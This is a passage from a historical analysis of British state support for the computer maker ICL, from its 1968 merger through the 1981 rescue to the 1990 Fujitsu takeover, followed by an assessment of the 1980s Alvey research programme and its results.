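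Price had further doubts about the shareholding. He and his party had already supported the Lords in a dispute over the minister's right to buy shares (Hansard's *Contents of Schemes*), and he now quoted a Times leader saying that a tenth of the company was too little to control it and that the profits would be "peanuts". Bray replied that if the sums were so small, the government was achieving a great deal for its money. Osborn, who thought ICL would almost certainly fail if the state withdrew its money, asked what a future minister could do if the company was lagging in five, ten or fifteen years. In his closing speech, Bray answered many detailed questions about share classes and valuation dates but did not answer Osborn's question.

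## How did ICL fare with the state as shareholder and customer?

ICL grew quickly for most of the 1970s, nearly collapsed in 1981 and became a subsidiary of Fujitsu in 1990. In 1968 John Osborn had asked what a future minister could do if the company fell behind, and nobody answered him. In practice, Edward Heath's government gave ICL £40 million of repayable aid and Margaret Thatcher's guaranteed up to £200 million of its borrowing, although both had taken office hoping to stay out of industry.

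### The new range

ICL chose the design for its new computers in May 1969. Virgilio Pasquali, who led the design team, recalled in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2005) that by the end of that year the company was looking for partners to share the cost. It came closest to a deal with CII, which the French government had fostered to compete with IBM. To suit CII, ICL changed how its new range would store data, and in July 1971 engineers from both sides agreed the outline of a joint range. CII withdrew after the French state approved more money for it. The merger that created ICL had helped it attract a European partner, as Tony Benn had hoped, but a partner with its own subsidy needed the deal less.

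The 2900 series came out in October 1974, two years late, mostly because of software problems. ICL also wrote software that let a 2900 imitate a 1900 or a System 4, and later software that let old and new programs run side by side. According to Pasquali, this required "great development expenditure". The engineers who studied the problem in 1967 had correctly judged that it could be solved, and had sensibly not guessed the cost.

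John Garrett, speaking for Labour, told the Commons in April 1981 that ICL had spent about £500 million on the 2900 series (Hansard, 1981). The state's 1968 research grants and the Heath government's aid totalled £53.5 million, which could have paid for little more than a tenth of that.

### The £40 million

ICL's requests for help varied widely. In December 1971 it asked the government to underwrite £35 million, after Peter Hall, one of its executives, had sounded out Whitehall about the figure. A new chairman, Tom Hudson, then told ministers that the company needed £107 million. Geoff Cross, who arrived as managing director in May 1972, cut the request to £50 million. That summer Burroughs, an American manufacturer, made a takeover approach. Christopher Chataway, the minister responsible, told MPs that any foreign link must leave substantial research, manufacturing and marketing "controlled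 in this country" (Hansard, 1972).

The government agreed to give ICL £14.2 million in July 1972 and later added £25.8 million. In return, for seven years ICL was to repay a quarter of any profit above 7.5 per cent of turnover. Hall recalled that the company could easily keep its profit below that line and repaid nothing. The accounts are consistent with this. In 1979, an outstanding year, ICL made £45 million on a turnover of £624 million, or 7.2 per cent. Even a profit of £60 million would have meant repaying only about £3 million. Hall suspected that the government had never expected its money back and had written the terms to satisfy critical politicians.

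### Buying computers without competition

David Howell, a minister in the Civil Service Department, set out the purchasing rule in Hansard (1971). Departments would invite only ICL to bid (a "single tender") for any computer more powerful than Atlas, a very large machine that Ferranti had built in the early 1960s. ICL's price, performance and delivery date had to be satisfactory. Firms competed to supply smaller machines, unless a department needed one compatible with its existing equipment.

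Until then, departments could also favour a British machine in an open competition if it cost only a little more. Howell dropped this allowance because no British firm had ever won a contract because of it. Presumably British bids either won without help or lost by too much for it to matter. Buying from ICL without competing bids had a larger effect. Between April 1971 and June 1972, ICL won 15 of the government's 21 contracts for administrative and general-purpose systems by single tender, according to Hansard (1972). Ministers also asked the nationalised industries to follow the same policy.

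Hall thought the rule strange. He argued that if ICL was competitive on price, performance and delivery, it would have won the order anyway, and that it needed the orders it could not win. In his recollection, the policy worked because civil servants, with ICL's help, did their best to prove to themselves that its bid was competitive. He believed the company would not have survived without the policy. He also said that ICL made exceptional efforts in return. When a minister once asked Arthur Humphreys, then managing director, whether a machine would arrive on time and work, Humphreys said yes, to Hall's horror, and ICL spent "an awful lot of money" making it true.

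The people who used the machines were less satisfied. Abram, the editor of Archives of IT, quotes Sir Peter Gershon's memories of starting his career at ICL. Most of Gershon's customers were unhappy with their computers, which had many technical faults, and government customers often resented being told what to buy. ICL eventually set up a Government Relations Improvement Programme (GRIP). Hall and Gershon may both be right, since a machine can arrive on time and still suit its users badly.

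The extra cost of buying from ICL is unknown. When an MP asked for it, the minister Charles Morris replied that the government did not publish differences between tenders, and that every large ICL machine bought for central government since March 1971 had come by single tender (Hansard 1975). There were therefore no rival quotes to compare. Departments paid any extra cost from their own equipment budgets, which Reay Atkinson, a former head of the government's computer agency, wrote made the policy "acceptable to HM Treasury". A grant to ICL would have counted as industrial support, but any premium on a tax office's computer looked like part of the cost of collecting tax.

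### How much did ICL depend on the government?

Exports made up about a third of ICL's revenue in 1972 and more than half by the end of the decade, so Archives of IT cannot be right that the company relied "almost wholly" on the British public sector.

Central government's direct purchases from ICL were quite small. In 1974–75 the Central Computer Agency spent £20.1 million on buying equipment and £3.0 million on hiring it, and Hansard (1976) gives ICL's share as 49 per cent of the purchases and 37 per cent of the hire, or about £11 million in total. ICL's turnover had been £150 million in 1972 and was growing, so these orders made up at most about 7 per cent of its business. Rivals took about half of the agency's spending despite the preference for ICL.

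Another estimate is higher. By 1981 central government departments were using more than £300 million of ICL equipment, and the company valued all its customers' equipment at over £2,000 million, so their share was roughly 15 per cent. Since about half of ICL's business was abroad, the government's share of the British half may have been nearer 30 per cent. Neither calculation includes local councils, universities or nationalised industries, which would raise the public share further.

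### Growth, and a shareholder who stayed in the background

Cross reorganised the company, made senior managers answerable for their finances and bought the business-machine division of Singer, the sewing machine maker. Between 1972 and 1979, turnover grew by more than 20 per cent a year and profit rose from £3 million to £45 million. By 1979 prices had risen to about 2.6 times their 1972 level, so turnover grew by some 60 per cent in real terms, or about 7 per cent a year. This was still a good record for a British manufacturer in that decade.

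The state's stake rose to 25 per cent after Labour returned to power in 1974 and set up the National Enterprise Board to hold shares in industry. The Board had little to do with how ICL was run. Kenneth Baker, the Conservative minister for information technology, said in June 1981 that it had taken no active role in management or policy and had contributed no funds. Baker had a motive to play down the Board's role, because his government had told it to sell its shares, and the Times had suggested that its routine monitoring could have given early warning of trouble.

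The payroll figures support Baker. David Mellor, the Conservative MP for Putney, where ICL had its headquarters, told the Commons that pay had averaged 44 per cent of revenue from 1973 to 1977 and had since reached 51 per cent (Hansard 1981). The average at four American rivals was 43 per cent. Mellor traced the trouble to Cross's departure. The Board still owned a quarter of the company at that point, so it either missed the change or did nothing about it.

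The shares did make money. Garrett put the profit on selling them at £24 million.

### The crisis of 1981

In January 1979 IBM announced its 4300 range, which cut prices to between a third and a quarter of their previous level. ICL still had a record year, but its profit fell sharply in the second half of the year to September 1980, and it began to lose money that winter.

The usual figure for ICL's 1981 loss is £18.7 million. It appears in Classe, in the company history *ICL plc*, and in two accounts from Archives of IT, which lists that history among its sources. But Baker told the Commons that ICL had lost £33.9 million before tax in the six months to March 1981. For both figures to be right on the same basis, ICL would have had to make a profit of £15.2 million in the next six months, while cutting 17 per cent of its workforce. The £18.7 million may be a loss on some narrower measure.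 Baker's figure is more reliable because he was quoting results that ICL had published the month he spoke.

ICL's chairman blamed inflation, high interest rates and above all the pound's rapid rise, which hurt a company that exported half its output. Conservative MPs blamed the managers, who in Mellor's view had pursued volume instead of profit. Both explanations are partly right. ICL spent eight percentage points more of its revenue on payroll than its rivals did, which on its 1979 turnover would be £50 million a year, more than that year's profit. But payroll also rises as a share of revenue when sales fall, so the crisis caused some of the gap.

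The end of purchasing preference did not cause ICL's losses. The preference expired on 31 December 1980 because European Community and world trade rules no longer allowed it. ICL lost £24.4 million in the three months before that date and £9.5 million in the three months after.

### Why ministers rescued it

Sir Keith Joseph, who had mocked Benn's Industrial Expansion Bill in 1968, was now Industry Secretary. In March 1981 he announced a guarantee of up to £200 million for two years, on top of £70 million that the banks were lending at their own risk. Sperry Univac, an American company, was interested in buying ICL for a reported £80 million. *Future of ICL*, a minute from Baker to Thatcher, dealt with the possibility of receivership.

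Joseph insisted that he had not changed his mind about intervention. His reason, according to the statement in Hansard's *International Computers Ltd*, was that some 20 departments ran vital work on ICL machines, including defence, tax and social security. If ICL had stopped supporting them, he said, the taxpayer would have faced a very large bill. Thirteen years of preference, meant to stop Britain depending on foreign suppliers, had helped to make the government dependent on a single domestic one, and a minister who disliked subsidies could not let it fail. Barney Hayhoe, the minister for the civil service, soon wrote to Joseph about further difficulties arising from "Government dependence on ICL computers".

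When the Conservative MP Nick Budgen asked whether anyone had found out what such a guarantee would cost on the private market, Baker said that, as far as he knew, nobody had. The state did not ask for shares either. Hart (2026) finds in *British Industrial Policy* that both parties came to accept rescuing large firms they thought crucial to the economy, whatever they had said in opposition. Joseph's successor, Patrick Jenkin, extended the guarantee in November 1981 and set it to shrink by £50 million a year until it ended in March 1986.

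### From British champion to Japanese subsidiary

The new managing director, Robb Wilmot, was 36 and came from the American chip maker Texas Instruments. He cancelled ICL's own development of advanced chips, saying that even if it became competitive "we will only be competitive for a microsecond". Fujitsu would instead make chips that ICL designed. Officials at the British embassy in Tokyo gave the deal political support, and the government, as a major user of ICL machines, welcomed it in Parliament. Ministers now accepted foreign components as the way to keep a British manufacturer in business.

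ICL recovered commercially after Wilmot cut the workforce by a third and the chips made its mainframes profitable again, which paid for smaller systems. Standard Telephones and Cables (STC) bought the company in 1984 because it expected computing and telecommunications to merge, as Plessey had expected in 1967. Few of the expected benefits appeared, and STC soon had a financial crisis. Within a few years ICL was earning 60 per cent of the group's profits.

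In 1990 Fujitsu paid £734 million for 80 per cent of ICL, valuing the company at about £918 million. After inflation, that valuation was more than six times what Sperry Univac had reportedly been ready to pay in 1981. The gain went to private shareholders, because the state had taken on the risk of the guarantee without taking shares.

### Why ICL did not stay independent

Of the explanations for ICL's losses, the merger is the one most closely tied to the 1968 decision, because bridging the two ranges cost ICL so much. It made the company's start harder but did not stop it from growing. ICL went on to have its best years, and the losses came more than a decade after the merger. IBM was about 28 times ICL's size in 1968 and about 15 times its size in 1981.

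Martin Campbell-Kelly's *ICL: A Business and Technical History* (1989) gives more weight to IBM, finance and management. Hall quotes its conclusion that the Treasury's meanness left ICL "financially hobbled from the day it began operations". David Talbot, another former executive, said that ICL had to run a global business on a bank overdraft. By 1981 ICL was spending about £60 million a year on research and development, more than its best annual profit. If sales in 1979 had fallen by a tenth and costs had stayed the same, a £45 million profit would have become a £17 million loss. ICL did not have the large reserves it needed to wait for sales to recover, so it had to go to its bankers.

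More public money would not necessarily have saved ICL. Hall puts French support for computer makers at £139 million from 1966 to 1975, German support at £365 million from 1967 to 1975 and British support at £31 million. The British figure seems to leave out much of the £40 million in aid. Including all of it would bring the British total to about £66 million, still less than half the French total and under a fifth of the German. Hall doubted that France or Germany had done any better. All three countries kept a domestic manufacturer for a time, but none of them displaced IBM.

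Mar Hicks, a historian of technology, offers a different explanation in *Programmed Inequality* (2017). The civil service had long employed women to operate its computers, in low-paid grades with few prospects. As computers became more important, officials wanted young men of managerial rank to take over, but could not find enough. Officials therefore wanted a few very large central machines that a small staff could control. In Hicks's account, the government steered ICL towards such machines while the market was moving to smaller ones.

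The purchasing rule fits this argument well, since it protected ICL only on machines larger than Atlas. So does the fact that, when IBM cut its prices, ICL had its own fast chips for its top models but needed a cheaper technology for the smaller ones. The sales figures fit less well. Half of ICL's customers by value were abroad, where British officials had no say, and the company took more than 1,000 orders in just over a year for the medium-sized ME29. Mainframes also remained its main source of profit long after 1981. Government demand probably influenced what ICL designed, but it was too small a part of the business to explain the company's difficulties alone. These figures can't be used to test Hicks's claims about staffing, which rest on civil service records.

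### What Britain gained

The public cost, as far as anyone can count it, was modest.

| Support | Amount | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants from 1968 | £13.5 million | No repayment due |
| Aid from 1972 | £40 million | Nothing, according to Hall |
| Shares, until 1980 | 10.5 per cent of ICL, later 25 per cent | About £24 million profit |
| Single-tender orders, until 1980 | Extra cost unknown | The computers |
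| Loan guarantee from 1981 | Up to £200 million | No shares |

The state spent about £30 million on ICL in grants and aid after subtracting its profit on the shares, not counting interest or any premium that departments paid on their purchases. In return, Britain had a domestic supplier of large computers for two decades. ICL employed 23,000 people in the country in 1981, many of them highly skilled. It sold more than £300 million abroad in 1980, six times as much as in 1973. Its engineers' skill in computer-aided design also gave it something to offer Fujitsu in their deal.

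Some of this would have happened without the merger. ICT and English Electric might have carried on for some years or sold out to American firms that kept part of the staff, and skilled engineers could have found other work. Although ICL was exporting half its output, the policy fell short of Benn's aim for trade. Garrett said that imports had risen from 20 to 60 per cent of the British market for computers and related equipment in ten years.

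### The Horizon system

ICL is now best known for a later scandal. In the 1990s its subsidiary ICL Pathway built Horizon, the accounting system for Post Office branches. The Post Office used shortfalls recorded by Horizon to prosecute hundreds of people who ran branches. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could produce false shortfalls and had done so many times.

Horizon bears on how far a public customer should trust a supplier's assurances. Mann's briefing for the Social Security Secretary, *Visit of Mr Yakamoto, Chairman of Fujitsu to SoS*, included a draft line expressing confidence that ICL Pathway would deliver, when ICL was defending a High Court case over another project. ICL had its own reasons to want Horizon to look like a success. In its accounts for 1997, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), managers described a profit margin of about 2 per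 cent and said they were competing for billions of pounds of similar government contracts.

The scandal has little bearing on the 1968 merger. Fujitsu had owned most of ICL since 1990, six years before the contract, and became its sole owner in 1998. ICL Pathway won the privately financed contract in a competition, long after the government had stopped buying ICL's large machines by single tender. The Post Office and its supplier could have made the same mistakes even if ICL had never received public money.

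## What did the Alvey programme achieve?

Alvey left Britain with more computing researchers and closer links between universities and companies, but the country's leading electronics firms kept losing ground. Earlier governments had backed one computer maker, ICL. Alvey instead spread public money across 115 firms and many universities, mostly for research well before the product stage, so ministers could help the industry without openly favouring one company.

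### Lighthill's report and a new name for AI

Alvey was the first large British programme to include AI, and it followed a bad decade for AI researchers. In the early 1970s, groups at Edinburgh and Sussex were asking the Science Research Council, which paid for university science, for more money, partly to buy expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Sir Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill explained in the Science Research Council's *Part I Artificial Intelligence* that he had agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

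James Lighthill's 1973 report divided the field into three parts. He approved of two: advanced automation, which meant building machines for particular tasks, and the use of computers to study the brain. He saw no future in the third, which was meant to join the other two and consisted mainly of building robots that imitated a range of human abilities. He expected little from AI research for the next 25 years. According to the House of Lords appendix, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and Stuart Sutherland of Sussex objected that "robot-building" was a poor name for the field's basic research, and that Britain would have to invest heavily in that research to compete.

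Historians disagree about how independent Lighthill was. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) cites Jon Agar's finding that Lighthill received quite a strong steer on what to conclude. His report also had less formal force than its reputation suggests. According to *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, the report never went to the research council's governing body, whose official policy still marked machine intelligence for more support. Even so, academics and funders lost confidence in AI, and according to *Lighthill 1973 Report* the slump lasted almost ten years.

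In September 1982 the research council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), held a meeting to review AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS. The council accepted the findings, which became the AI part of Alvey. Georghiou recalls that leading AI academics coined the term to distance the field from Lighthill's criticism and to avoid the looser label "expert systems", which meant programs that imitated a specialist's decisions by applying hand-written rules.

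### Japan's plan and the Alvey committee

Japan presented its Fifth Generation plans at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. The new computers were meant to reason with concepts, work on many parts of a problem at once, and handle speech and images. After ten years the project had produced fast prototype computers and software to run on them, but no intelligent machine, and some of its results were already obsolete. An outside reviewer concluded in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the original announcement had raised expectations the project could never have satisfied.

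But nobody knew that in 1982. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a doctoral thesis that draws on 61 interviews, traces Alvey's origins to both Japan and the British research council SERC. British researchers and officials met at Abingdon in January 1982 and drew up a programme. The industry then asked for an inquiry, and ministers set up John Alvey's committee, which reported that September.

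Alvey wanted to start from the market. He told the journalist Kenneth Owen that he had spent about an hour of the first meeting arguing for "something that looked like a business case" and then given up. The committee talked instead about "enabling technologies", which many later products would need. Ostler (1990) regards this as a triumph of academics and public planners over entrepreneurs. His paper, *The Alvey Programme*, reviews the book that Owen wrote with the programme's director, Brian Oakley. Ostler had worked for two years in the department that ran the programme's successor, so he knew the system well, but he had joined after the Alvey programme's main decisions.

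### Why Thatcher's government agreed

In 1978 Sir Keith Joseph said in a speech that governments could not identify winners in advance, and that winners did not need taxpayers' money anyway. Four years later he sat in the Cabinet that considered Alvey's proposal. By then Patrick Jenkin had replaced him as Industry Secretary, and the minister for information technology was Kenneth Baker, who believed in supporting industry. Keliher shows that the government had begun to move towards intervention in autumn 1980, when high interest rates and a strong pound were hurting manufacturers and the Financial Times reported a new policy of "constructive intervention".

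Hansard records Lord Trefgarne repeating Jenkin's announcement to the Lords on 28 April 1983. Jenkin argued that the task was "beyond the resources of any single enterprise". This was a market argument for intervention, since each firm would hesitate to pay for basic technology that its rivals could also use. The research was also far enough from products that ministers could say they were not picking companies. Lord Bruce of Donington, for Labour, welcomed the government's "conversion" to public funding.

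The programme also cost the Treasury very little extra. Jenkin said the £200 million would "not add to existing allocations" over the period for which the government had already planned its spending. In effect, three public bodies had to find the money in budgets they already had.

Georghiou repeats a story that Sir Arnold Weinstock, the head of GEC, persuaded Thatcher to back the programme against her instincts, but calls it only an allegation. Keliher's explanation, which has more evidence behind it, is that ministers and officials knew too little about the technology to judge the proposals, so they depended on the companies that stood to gain. One of his interviewees, from a leading software house, described the support for chips as "the electronics mafia ripping off the public purse". A senior government technologist rejected this in crude terms. A software company had reason to resent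 money going to chip makers, but the committee's membership and the programme's later spending give the complaint some support.

### Who paid what

The government's £200 million covered the full cost of research in universities, which the committee had estimated at £50 million, and half the cost of research in companies, which it had estimated at £300 million. The Department of Industry provided £110 million, SERC £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million.

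The committee had wanted about £234 million because it had recommended that the state pay 90 per cent of the cost of some company projects. Paying 50 per cent instead saved the state 40p per pound of research, so the £34 million cut implies that the committee had intended the higher rate for about £85 million of research.

Ministers refused the higher rate because they feared that a firm paying only a tenth of the bill would do research for its own sake and lose sight of what it could sell. Companies also had to share what they learned with their partners and license it on reasonable terms to others in the programme. Lord Avebury, a Liberal, thought firms might not join if they had to pay half the cost and then let competitors use the results. Enough firms joined to use up the money, but the rule may have influenced what they were willing to work on, since a firm had little reason to bring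 its most valuable ideas to a project whose results its competitors could license.

### How the programme ran

Alvey's committee had chosen four areas of research. The first was very large-scale integration, which meant designing and making chips with huge numbers of circuits. Keliher puts public spending on chips designed for particular uses at more than £70 million, over a third of the government's total. The second was software engineering, where the aim was more reliable ways to write large programs. The third, the "man-machine interface", covered speech and image processing, displays and ease of use. The fourth, IKBS, covered computer vision, language, and programs that reasoned from stored knowledge.

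Oakley, who had been Secretary of SERC, ran the programme from 1983 to 1987 with a small directorate in the Department of Industry. Many of its staff were on loan from companies. A board of industrialists under Sir Robert Telford supervised the programme. Oakley gave each research area its own director and preferred to reach decisions by consensus. In his words, "I allowed discussions to ramble on". Communications research, which Alvey's committee had called vital, mostly dropped out of the programme, and Oakley thought that this had "probably" happened by default. He left out database research on the grounds that Britain had few producers of database software, although Lord Flowers had asked for it in the House of Lords (Hansard, 18 January 1984).

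Firms generally had to form a consortium to get money, usually with a university and often with competitors. Alvey's managers assumed that companies knew how to write agreements for joint research. Most did not, and many projects started late while the partners argued over terms. The European programme, ESPRIT, avoided this by putting standard terms in its contracts. Oakley also chose not to insist that one partner lead each project, because he wanted the partners to cooperate as equals. He later decided this had been a mistake and that projects without strong management tended to have weak cooperation.

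Coordination work grows quickly as partners join, since two partners have one relationship to manage and five have ten. Most of this work is the same whether the project is large or small, so it weighed most on small projects. At least 50 of the roughly 113 firms counted in the House of Lords appendix had fewer than 400 employees. Many of them partnered with a large company and in effect became its subcontractors. Some still did well, acquiring technology for a small investment.

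The programme also had large demonstrators, meant to show the new technologies working together in real uses. ICL and the Department of Health and Social Security planned a system to help people deal with complicated legislation. GEC worked with Edinburgh's AI department and the National Engineering Laboratory on "Design to Product", which would turn a design into a finished, assembled part with very little human help. Plessey wanted a word processor that people could operate entirely by voice.

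In the biggest project, Flagship, ICL and Plessey worked with Imperial College London and Manchester University to build a parallel computer, with £15.5 million for the first three years. A February 1986 newspaper article, *British plan for fifth generation computer*, described a machine that would talk in several languages and simulate thought, much like what Japan had promised and would fail to deliver.

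### The British computer that researchers did not want

The directorate bought British computers in bulk partly out of patriotism and partly so that teams with identical machines could exchange programs easily. It chose the Series 63, a new machine that GEC had announced in May 1983, a month after the government approved Alvey.

GEC sold only about 22 of its Series 63 computers, and the first ten went to universities in the Alvey programme early in 1984. Our Computer Heritage's *GEC Computers Ltd* (2015) records that six of the ten sites also had a VAX, an American machine made by Digital Equipment Corporation, and that academics soon decided they preferred it. This weakens the practical argument for the purchase, because if the aim was to give everyone the same computer, the VAX was the obvious choice.

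In 1986 Aaron Sloman, a professor of AI at Sussex, complained about the rule to Sir Austin Bide, who was leading an inquiry into what should follow Alvey. Sloman said it had held up important research and moved highly skilled people from advanced work to "low-level software development". The VAX had years of software behind it, whereas researchers with a Series 63 had to write much of what they needed themselves. This used up the time of skilled researchers, which the programme was already short of. Georghiou describes another project that fell behind because its contract required British hardware. Someone compared this to driving a Trabant, a very basic East German car, when a Ferrari was available.

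The purchase also failed to save GEC's computer subsidiary, which was in serious financial difficulty by 1984 and stopped developing the Series 63. Many of the machines ended up storing files for workstations made by Sun, another American company. GEC had developed the Series 63 with AB Dick, a Chicago maker of office copying equipment, so it was not entirely British.

Oakley called the decision "an expensive mistake", but nobody seems to have estimated the loss. Ostler notes that Oakley and Owen give no figure in pounds or working time, though they say that the AI researchers suffered more than the software engineers. As with ICL's government customers, the people harmed by buying British had not made the decision.

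### What the evaluators measured

The Department of Industry and SERC commissioned an independent evaluation of the programme from the Science Policy Research Unit at Sussex and a policy research group at Manchester. The two teams followed Alvey while it ran, from 1983 to 1990, and published their results in Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991).

When evaluators study a programme as it happens, participants do not have to remember years later what they expected at the start. In one of the methods, co-nomination analysis, the evaluators asked researchers to name other people whose work mattered to them, so that they could map the links between people and see which groups were in contact.

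They judged Alvey against the three kinds of objective it had set itself.

| Objective | What it meant | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Develop advanced techniques that many products could use | Largely met, though less so in IKBS |
| Structural | Strengthen a weak and scattered research community | Met: more than 5,000 people took part and links improved, but no important new centres appeared |
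| Strategic | Make British firms more competitive | Not met: GEC, Plessey and others continued to lose ground |

The first finding relies heavily on the participants' own opinions, and people who have spent several years on a project tend to think it went well. The low marks for IKBS are harder to dismiss because they go against that tendency. The marks may be low because AI researchers disagreed about the purpose of their field and lost more than others to the Series 63. The researchers may also have had too little time. Oakley said that their plan had always needed ten years, but Ostler, who was later responsible for IKBS in the department, had never heard of a ten-year plan.

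The trade deficit in information technology is poor evidence for the third finding. Alvey's directors expected it to reach £1 billion by 1990, but it passed that mark in 1984, the year the directorate announced its first major joint project, so Alvey could not have caused or prevented the deterioration. The decline of the leading companies over the rest of the decade is better evidence, though not conclusive.

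The evaluators also considered value for money. *The Impact and Effectiveness of Policies to Support Collaboration for R&D* (Cunningham and Gök, 2012), a review for the innovation charity Nesta, reports that benefits exceeded costs for the great majority of academic teams and about three-quarters of the industrial ones. Cunningham and Gök, who admire the evaluation as pioneering, both worked at Manchester, where half of it was done.

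A project can be good for a company without being good for the public. Suppose a project costs £1 million, the firm pays half, and the firm gains £600,000. The firm is £100,000 better off, but the project has lost £400,000 overall unless its partners, customers or competitors also gain. If the industrial teams counted only their own half of the cost, their verdict is weak evidence of whether Alvey was worth £350 million, and even on that basis a quarter of them could not report a clear benefit.

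Companies learned a good deal from academics through the programme, but academics learned less from companies and were often very critical of their industrial partners. Companies also shared little know-how with each other. This undermines Jenkin's case for Alvey, which was that firms had to pool their efforts because none of them could do the work alone.

### Why so little reached the market

The evaluators thought that restricting Alvey to pre-competitive research was one of the main reasons it did so little for competitiveness. Alvey did not pay for a company to turn a promising result into a product, build a factory or sales team, or survive until customers came. Firms also changed strategy halfway through projects, which left their partners without a route to market, and many had weak links between their laboratories and their production managers.

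Flowers had predicted much of this in January 1984, when the programme was a few months old. In the Lords debate he called it "technology push" and said it needed more "application pull" from customers. He said that venture capitalists usually wanted their money back in about four years and that Alvey's results would take longer. He proposed a public fund to invest in longer-term applications alongside private investors. The evaluators' recommendations seven years later included better ways of supplying "patient" capital, meaning money from investors willing to wait.

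Ministers saw the programme as a single five-year effort to get the industry moving, but Oakley's staff at the directorate assumed that a second phase would follow and planned some work that only made sense over ten years. Bide's committee did propose a second phase, with more attention to customers and applications, but the government turned it down in 1988. Much work therefore stopped at the point where companies would have had to start developing products.

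There were also too few companies able to use the results. Keliher blames the influence of the large defence and telecommunications firms, which had the technical knowledge, ran the major projects and supplied much of the directorate's staff. He says they steered research towards their own short-term needs, and that the industry became more dependent on the government. Sir John Fairclough, the government's chief scientific adviser, said Alvey's money did little to change companies' habits because it went to those that had long relied on the state to pay for most of their research.

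Flowers gave an example of how defence could distort research. Plessey was investing £50 million in a type of gallium arsenide chip for military radar, while Japan was spending about four times as much on a digital type for the commercial market. A defence ministry demands high performance and will pay for it, but it buys in small numbers, so a company that designs mainly for defence does not learn how to make millions of cheap, reliable chips.

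Alvey was short of skilled people throughout. The committee had recommended producing 780 more graduates in computing subjects and reversing a third of the recent cuts to universities. When Avebury asked in April 1983 whether the government would provide the extra graduates, Trefgarne said he would have to take advice and write to him. Ministers later paid for some new lecturers and student places, but Flowers thought Britain needed to train at least twice as many graduates over five years. The evaluators were still calling for more training in 1991.

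Mar Hicks's account of how employers passed over the women who had once run their computers offers a longer-term explanation for the shortage of staff. By the mid-1980s, 45 per cent of women working in computing had only part-time jobs. This can explain a general shortage of experienced staff better than it can explain a lack of AI specialists, because few people of either sex had trained in AI in the decade after Lighthill's report.

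### How much would have happened anyway?

Cunningham and Gök distinguish three kinds of additionality. Input additionality is the extra research that firms pay for because of a programme. Output additionality is the extra results, such as patents, products and sales. Behavioural additionality is a change in how firms work, for example in whether they cooperate with universities. Georghiou and his colleagues introduced the concept of behavioural additionality in 1995, a few years after they had finished evaluating Alvey.

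The evidence on whether Alvey increased research inputs is discouraging, because the programme drew partly on money and plans that already existed. Bill Fawcett, who ran Alvey's chip research, recognised that if GEC and Plessey would have done the work anyway, the grants changed nothing, and if they would not have, either Alvey or the companies had misjudged what was worth doing. He also wondered whom else he could support: "They're the ones in that business."

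Studies of similar programmes in other countries usually find that firms with public support spend more on research. But Cunningham and Gök warn that firms that already do a lot of joint research are also more likely to win grants, so a simple comparison cannot show which caused which. Results also vary by country. One study found that support was linked to higher research spending in Finland but not in Germany.

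The case that Alvey changed firms' behaviour is stronger. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, ran nine national pilot studies, and in eight of them between 42 and 70 per cent of projects involved more cooperation because of public support. In Britain's LINK scheme, which the government set up in 1986 for joint research between companies and universities, about half of the partnerships within projects were new. Alvey probably had a similar effect, since it made cooperation a condition of funding and many of its firms had never written a joint research agreement before.

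A better test is whether firms kept cooperating after Alvey's funding ended. Public support fell from about £40 million a year under Alvey to less than £20 million a year under its successor, which also set stricter limits on what companies could receive. Ostler reported in 1990 that few firms were applying to the new programme. This suggests that many had joined Alvey for the money, though the stricter limits would have put off some firms that did value cooperation. Others had moved to ESPRIT, where British participation grew. Timothy Walker, who ran the successor programme, argued against simply repeating Alvey, because a second attempt would be unnecessary if the first had broken down the barriers to cooperation and would not help if it had failed to.

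### Oakley's verdict

Oakley gave his conclusion in the subtitle of *Look Back in Alvey*, "Why Support for R&D Is Not Enough". He thought the programme had improved cooperation, trained highly skilled people and introduced new techniques into industry, but had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He blamed much of this on the wider economy, especially years of high interest rates.

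Interest rates matter more for research than for most investments because the returns come late. At 6 per cent, £100 due in five years is worth about £75 today, and at 12 per cent only £57. But interest rates cannot be the whole explanation. GEC was famous in the 1980s for its large cash reserves and did not need to borrow, though high rates did make it more attractive to leave the money in the bank. Oakley also had a reason to blame something outside his control, although he was otherwise very willing to criticise himself. Ostler thought this readiness to accept blame sometimes hid the details of what had gone wrong.

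Ostler was much harsher. He called Alvey "a happening, rather than a deliberate act", and pointed out that Britain had less of a chip industry at the end than at the beginning. Stansell, writing in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* as the last projects were finishing, praised the programme for attracting leading scientists back to Britain. Ostler was judging the industry, while Stansell was describing the research community, which the evaluators also thought had improved.

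### Did Alvey lead to Vodafone?

Georghiou agreed with Oakley that research support needed other policies alongside it, but looking back in 2018, he thought some benefits had taken decades to appear. His most striking example was a demonstrator led by the military radio maker Racal Electronics. He called it an important step towards the mobile phone network that became Vodafone.

Racal proposed to develop portable terminals that would use all four of Alvey's technologies to give drivers and business travellers information on the move. The Department of Industry announced the project in November 1983. Racal's partners were the software company SPL, the carmaker British Leyland, a research group at Loughborough University and the government's Transport and Road Research Laboratory. In January 1984 they were still studying what to build. Racal launched Vodafone in 1985.

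The dates make it very unlikely that Alvey produced the network. Racal won its licence in December 1982, four months before the government approved Alvey. It had to settle the network's design, equipment and sites well before opening, so a study that began in late 1983 could have had little influence on them. The first network also carried ordinary phone calls, which did not depend on the advanced terminals that the partners were planning. The network may instead have influenced the study, since Racal was about to open it and had good reason to find out what else it could sell to people in cars. Racal may well have learned something from the study that was useful for later services.

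Georghiou's other example is object-oriented programming, a way of building software from units that each contain data and the operations on it. Alvey supported work on it, and he notes that Microsoft was using it a quarter of a century later. Norwegian researchers had invented the approach in the 1960s, and Americans had developed it further in the 1970s. Alvey's managers recognised a good idea early, but Microsoft would almost certainly have adopted it without the programme.

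He also credits Alvey with a model of cooperation that both Britain and ESPRIT copied. The claim is convincing for Britain, because LINK followed within a few years and worked in much the same way. It is doubtful for ESPRIT, because when Trefgarne announced Alvey in April 1983, he told the Lords that ESPRIT already existed, that it was "not too dissimilar" and that some British companies were taking part.

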